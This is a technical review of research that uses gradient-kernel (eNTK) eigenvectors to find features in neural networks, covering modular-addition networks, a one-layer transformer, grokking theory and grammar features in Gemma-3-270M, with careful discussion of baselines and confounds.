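Reading a component's top examples cannot settle whether it matches anything inside the model, because people can find a theme in almost any list. A stricter test is to apply the decomposition to a network that researchers already understand and check whether it recovers the features the network uses. In a paper first posted in October 2025, Lin ran two such tests on small networks that add numbers, and then a looser one on the language model Gemma-3-270M. All three use the eNTK to decompose the gradients of a network's outputs, so the method closely resembles SVD-G without the random projection.

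### Kernel eigenvectors in image models

Researchers interpreted a gradient kernel's eigenvectors as features before they applied the idea to language models. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) tracked a network's kernel during training on a toy two-dimensional dataset. The twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent of the first, and the few dominant eigenvectors became highly correlated with the class labels. This doesn't show that the kernel also reveals the intermediate steps a network takes to predict those labels.

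*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) split a classifier of cars and planes into one function per eigenvector of the kernel, then differentiated each function with respect to the pixels to see what it responded to. The fourth seemed to track an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges, with similar results across seven architectures. The leading functions also tended to keep working under small pixel changes designed to cause errors. Many lower-ranked functions failed under these changes and looked random to people, but still predicted the label on unaltered images, so a useful feature need not rank near the top.

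These kernels describe infinitely wide networks, and calculating them requires only the architecture and the images, with no training. The dominant colour may therefore be a property of photographs of cars and planes rather than something a particular network learned. According to Lin, the closest earlier work is this paper and another from 2022 by Loo and colleagues, who also visualised kernel eigenvectors in small image models.

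### Addition on a 29-hour clock

Lin's first network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 28 and gives the remainder after division by 29, so 20 + 15 gives 6. There are 841 possible pairs, and Lin trained the network on 70 per cent of them. The network has a separate input for every value of each number, 512 hidden neurons that square what they receive, and one output per possible answer.

Earlier research had worked out the solution that such networks learn, which treats the numbers as positions on a circle. Each hidden neuron receives roughly cos u + cos v, where u = 2πka/29 and v = 2πkb/29, apart from constant shifts, and k is a whole-number frequency. Squaring gives

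(cos u + cos v)² = cos²u + cos²v + cos(u + v) + cos(u − v)

The term cos(u + v) depends on a + b, which is what the task requires. The output weights cancel most of the other terms, so that the output for answer q is approximately proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29), for k = 1, …, 14

This sum is 14 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer. The network therefore uses four families of features: waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has 28 members, a cosine and a sine at each of the 14 frequencies.

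Lin computed the gradients of one output at a time on the number pairs. The eigenvalues, averaged over outputs, form two blocks of 56, the combined size of two families, and each block ends in a steep drop. To compare a block with a family, Lin summed the squared inner products between every direction in the block and every member of the family. A block that contains the whole family scores 28, while 56 random directions have an expected score of 56 × 28/841, or about 1.9.

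| Directions | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 57 to 112 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The leading block also contains the waves in b, and the next block contains those in a − b. Networks trained on remainders after division by 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the corresponding sizes. Lin obtained this very close match without fitting anything.

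But the match is between whole blocks, not single directions. The eigenvalues within a block are nearly equal, so the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures of waves. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin separated them by looking within the leading block for directions v that minimise

Σ (v at (a, b) − v at (a + 1, b))²

over all pairs. The waves in b score zero, because they do not change with a, and the waves in a score more the higher their frequency. Repeating the step for b gave a basis that matched the waves one to one. The same approach worked approximately for the sums and differences.

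This repair requires knowing that the numbers form a circle, and nobody knows of a comparable structure for film reviews. Varimax would not be a substitute, because a wave's values are spread so evenly that the method would tend to produce mixtures of waves rather than single ones.

Lin also tried to interpret the separated directions without using their labels. A direction u gives any new input x the score Σᵢ uᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is the kernel and the xᵢ are the original examples. Lin started with random input values and adjusted them to raise this score. For a wave in b with frequency k, the adjusted values had k peaks across the inputs for b. Once the directions had been separated, someone who did not already know the wave could plausibly have recognised it from these peaks.

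### Waves that exist before training

The leading block matches the waves in a and b even in an untrained network. The similarity of two gradients at one weight matrix includes the factor h·h′, where h and h′ are the vectors entering that matrix. At the first layer, these vectors are the inputs themselves, so h·h′ is 1 for the pairs (3, 5) and (3, 8), which share a number. It is 0 for (3, 5) and (4, 8), which share none, so their first-layer gradients are perpendicular.

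Before training, the random weights give no number a special role, so the similarity of two pairs depends mainly on whether they share a number, not on which one. Adding 1 to every a, with 28 becoming 0, therefore barely changes the table of similarities. Waves are eigenvectors of any table with this symmetry, so the score of 27.54 reflects the data and the architecture, and would have been much the same if the network had learned nothing. Lin is more hopeful, suggesting that one might have predicted the use of waves from the kernel before training began.

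The waves in a + b are better evidence. The second block overlaps little with them at first, and the overlap rises smoothly during training. It rises fastest around epoch 75, when the network already answers its training pairs correctly and begins to answer unseen pairs correctly too. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, was complete by about epoch 100. The earlier version of the paper reported partial alignment well before this transition and a jump in the size of the eigenvalues during it.

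Even this result does not show that gradients are better than activations, because an uncentred SVD of the 512 hidden activations would return the same components as the output layer's part of the kernel, as with the unembedding matrix of a language model. The control for the small networks was a set of random vectors, which any sensible decomposition should beat.

### A transformer that settles on its own frequencies

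A one-layer transformer trained on the same task is a harder test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In Lin's main run, it used frequencies 1 and 12. The symmetry of the data does not distinguish these two from the other twelve, so a match with them has to come from training.

Lin decomposed the gradients of each weight matrix separately and took the top five directions. Each of the two frequencies gives a cosine and a sine wave, so a perfect score is 4. The attention matrices scored 3.86 and the MLP's input matrix scored 3.89 against cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) and sin(ωa) + sin(ωb), where ω is 2π/29 times the frequency. The unembedding matrix scored 3.97 against waves in a + b. This fits the order of the known computation, in which the model represents the two numbers separately before combining them.

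Four more runs, which Lin stopped after 4,000 epochs, had learned the task to different degrees. Expressed as percentages of a perfect score, their matches were:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Frequencies used | Attention | MLP input | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | 4 | 63% | 68% | 55% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 78% | 77% | 71% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 83% | 92% | 80% |
| 100% | 2 | 93% | 96% | 99% |

The match improves with accuracy in all three columns, as expected if the directions reflect what the network has learned. However, there were only four runs, and the most accurate one also had the fewest frequencies to match. Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide how many directions to compare. Without that number, the choice would have been hard, because the spectrum generally had no sharp drop in these runs.

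The unembedding result has the same limitation as the output layer of the first network. The attention and MLP input results do depend on backward signals, so their success is more specific to gradients.

### Why learned features might rise to the top

A later theory gives a reason for Lin's conjecture in networks trained with weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the observation that weight decay prevents a perfect fit. For a simple two-layer network with a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target that remains unfitted along an eigenvector is

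2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ is the eigenvalue and λ is the suitably scaled strength of the decay. If Λ is 2λ, half remains, and if Λ is 38λ, 5 per cent does.

In their simplified model, this leftover error makes the kernel grow along the same direction, while weight decay shrinks it. The direction's eigenvalue settles at a positive value if the target contains that direction, and otherwise decays to zero because there is no leftover error to sustain it. The kernel would then favour directions that the task needs.

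Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition with 97 numbers and averaged the network's kernel over all examples with the same answer. The leading eigenvectors became clearer waves between updates 3,000 and 20,000, largely after training accuracy had levelled off. Because the averaging uses the correct answers, the result confirms that the kernel changed but does not test unsupervised discovery.

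They also trained 7,560 small networks with different learning rates and decay strengths. As the theory predicts, the delay before generalisation was inversely proportional to the product of the two. They point out that linear models with fixed features show the same timing, so this timing cannot establish that changes in the kernel cause generalisation. The theory also assumes squared loss, treats each direction separately, and assumes that leftover error strengthens the kernel instead of weakening it.

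The theory also does not explain Lin's leading block. The correct answer depends on a + b and has zero projection onto any wave in a alone, so the simplified model predicts that those waves should fade, but in Lin's trained network they have the largest eigenvalues. The theory explains how the kernel comes to match a network's answers, whereas a search for behavioural factors must also find the intermediate steps. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) reports a similar match with answers in particle physics, where a known function that a network was fitting came to lie within the span of the kernel's first four eigenvectors.

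### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

No one has a full list of the features in a pretrained language model, so Lin used grammar as a substitute. The data were 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A separate tool labelled the grammar of the word that followed each window. For example, one window ends with "a pear fell from the" and the next word is "tree", so it counts as an example of a noun. The labels covered eight parts of speech and six finer properties, such as plural number and past tense. Lin dropped finer properties with fewer than 30 examples.

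Lin took the top 25 gradient directions at each of the model's 18 layers, 450 in total, and the same number of PCA directions from the activations. Lin scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen window with the feature has a higher coefficient than a randomly chosen window without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lin chose the best direction for each feature on one part of the data and calculated its score on the other, so a direction that scored well by luck on the first part would tend to score lower on the second.

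Gradient directions scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns they scored 0.994 against 0.964, meaning they put 6 pairs in every thousand in the wrong order instead of 36. For plurals the scores were 0.799 and 0.718. The exception was the third person, where PCA scored 0.859 and gradient directions 0.841.

Lin repeated the experiment on three new samples of windows, and gradients scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features, with an average lead of about 0.03. Scores for rare features can be noisy. With only 15 positive examples in the scoring part, an AUROC of 0.85 would typically be off by about 0.06, so the consistency across samples is more convincing than any single comparison. In the repeats, the best gradient direction always came from layers 11 to 17, and for proper nouns it came from layer 12 every time.

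The 14 features are not independent tests. If a past-tense verb follows 10 per cent of the windows and another kind of verb follows another 10 per cent, a direction that detected verbs perfectly but carried no information about tense would still score 0.94 on past tense. This is because most windows not followed by a past-tense verb are not followed by any verb. In the repeats, gradients scored between 0.973 and 0.987 on past tense and PCA between 0.947 and 0.965, so a large part of both scores could come from recognising verbs.

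A similar shortcut exists for nouns. Nearly all the windows in one of Lin's printed lists end with a word such as "the", "a" or "her". A direction that recognised these words would score well on nouns without tracking anything more abstract. Gemma may well use the same cue to predict nouns, but AUROC cannot distinguish a direction that reflects this prediction from one that reflects the last word in the window.

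Scoring on separate data makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that a typical direction is meaningful. Fourteen features can match at most 14 of the 450 directions, which leaves at least 436 unmatched. Some of these may represent features that the grammar labels do not cover, such as characters or events in the stories, and others may be mixtures. Matena and Raffel's test of whether a component's top examples share a predicted label counts every component of SVD-G, so a method can do well by Lin's measure and badly by theirs. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research agenda that Lin co-wrote, also caution that a language model's hierarchy of features may not match the ranking of kernel eigenvectors.

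PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. Lin does not compare the gradient directions with a sparse autoencoder or with ICA, which clearly outperformed PCA in Liu and Han's tests. The gradient directions' lead of 0.03 over PCA might not hold against a method that chooses better axes.

The model is small and the stories are simple, so the result may not carry over to larger models and more varied text. Computing time need not prevent a test on somewhat larger models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) applied a related kernel to Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters without storing the full matrix, although the purpose was to check the calculation, not to find features.

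Lin also did not move Gemma's parameters along any of the directions. Moving them along the best noun direction and measuring whether nouns become more or less likely would test whether that direction affects the model's predictions. Repeating the test with random directions of equal length would show whether the effect is specific to the noun direction.
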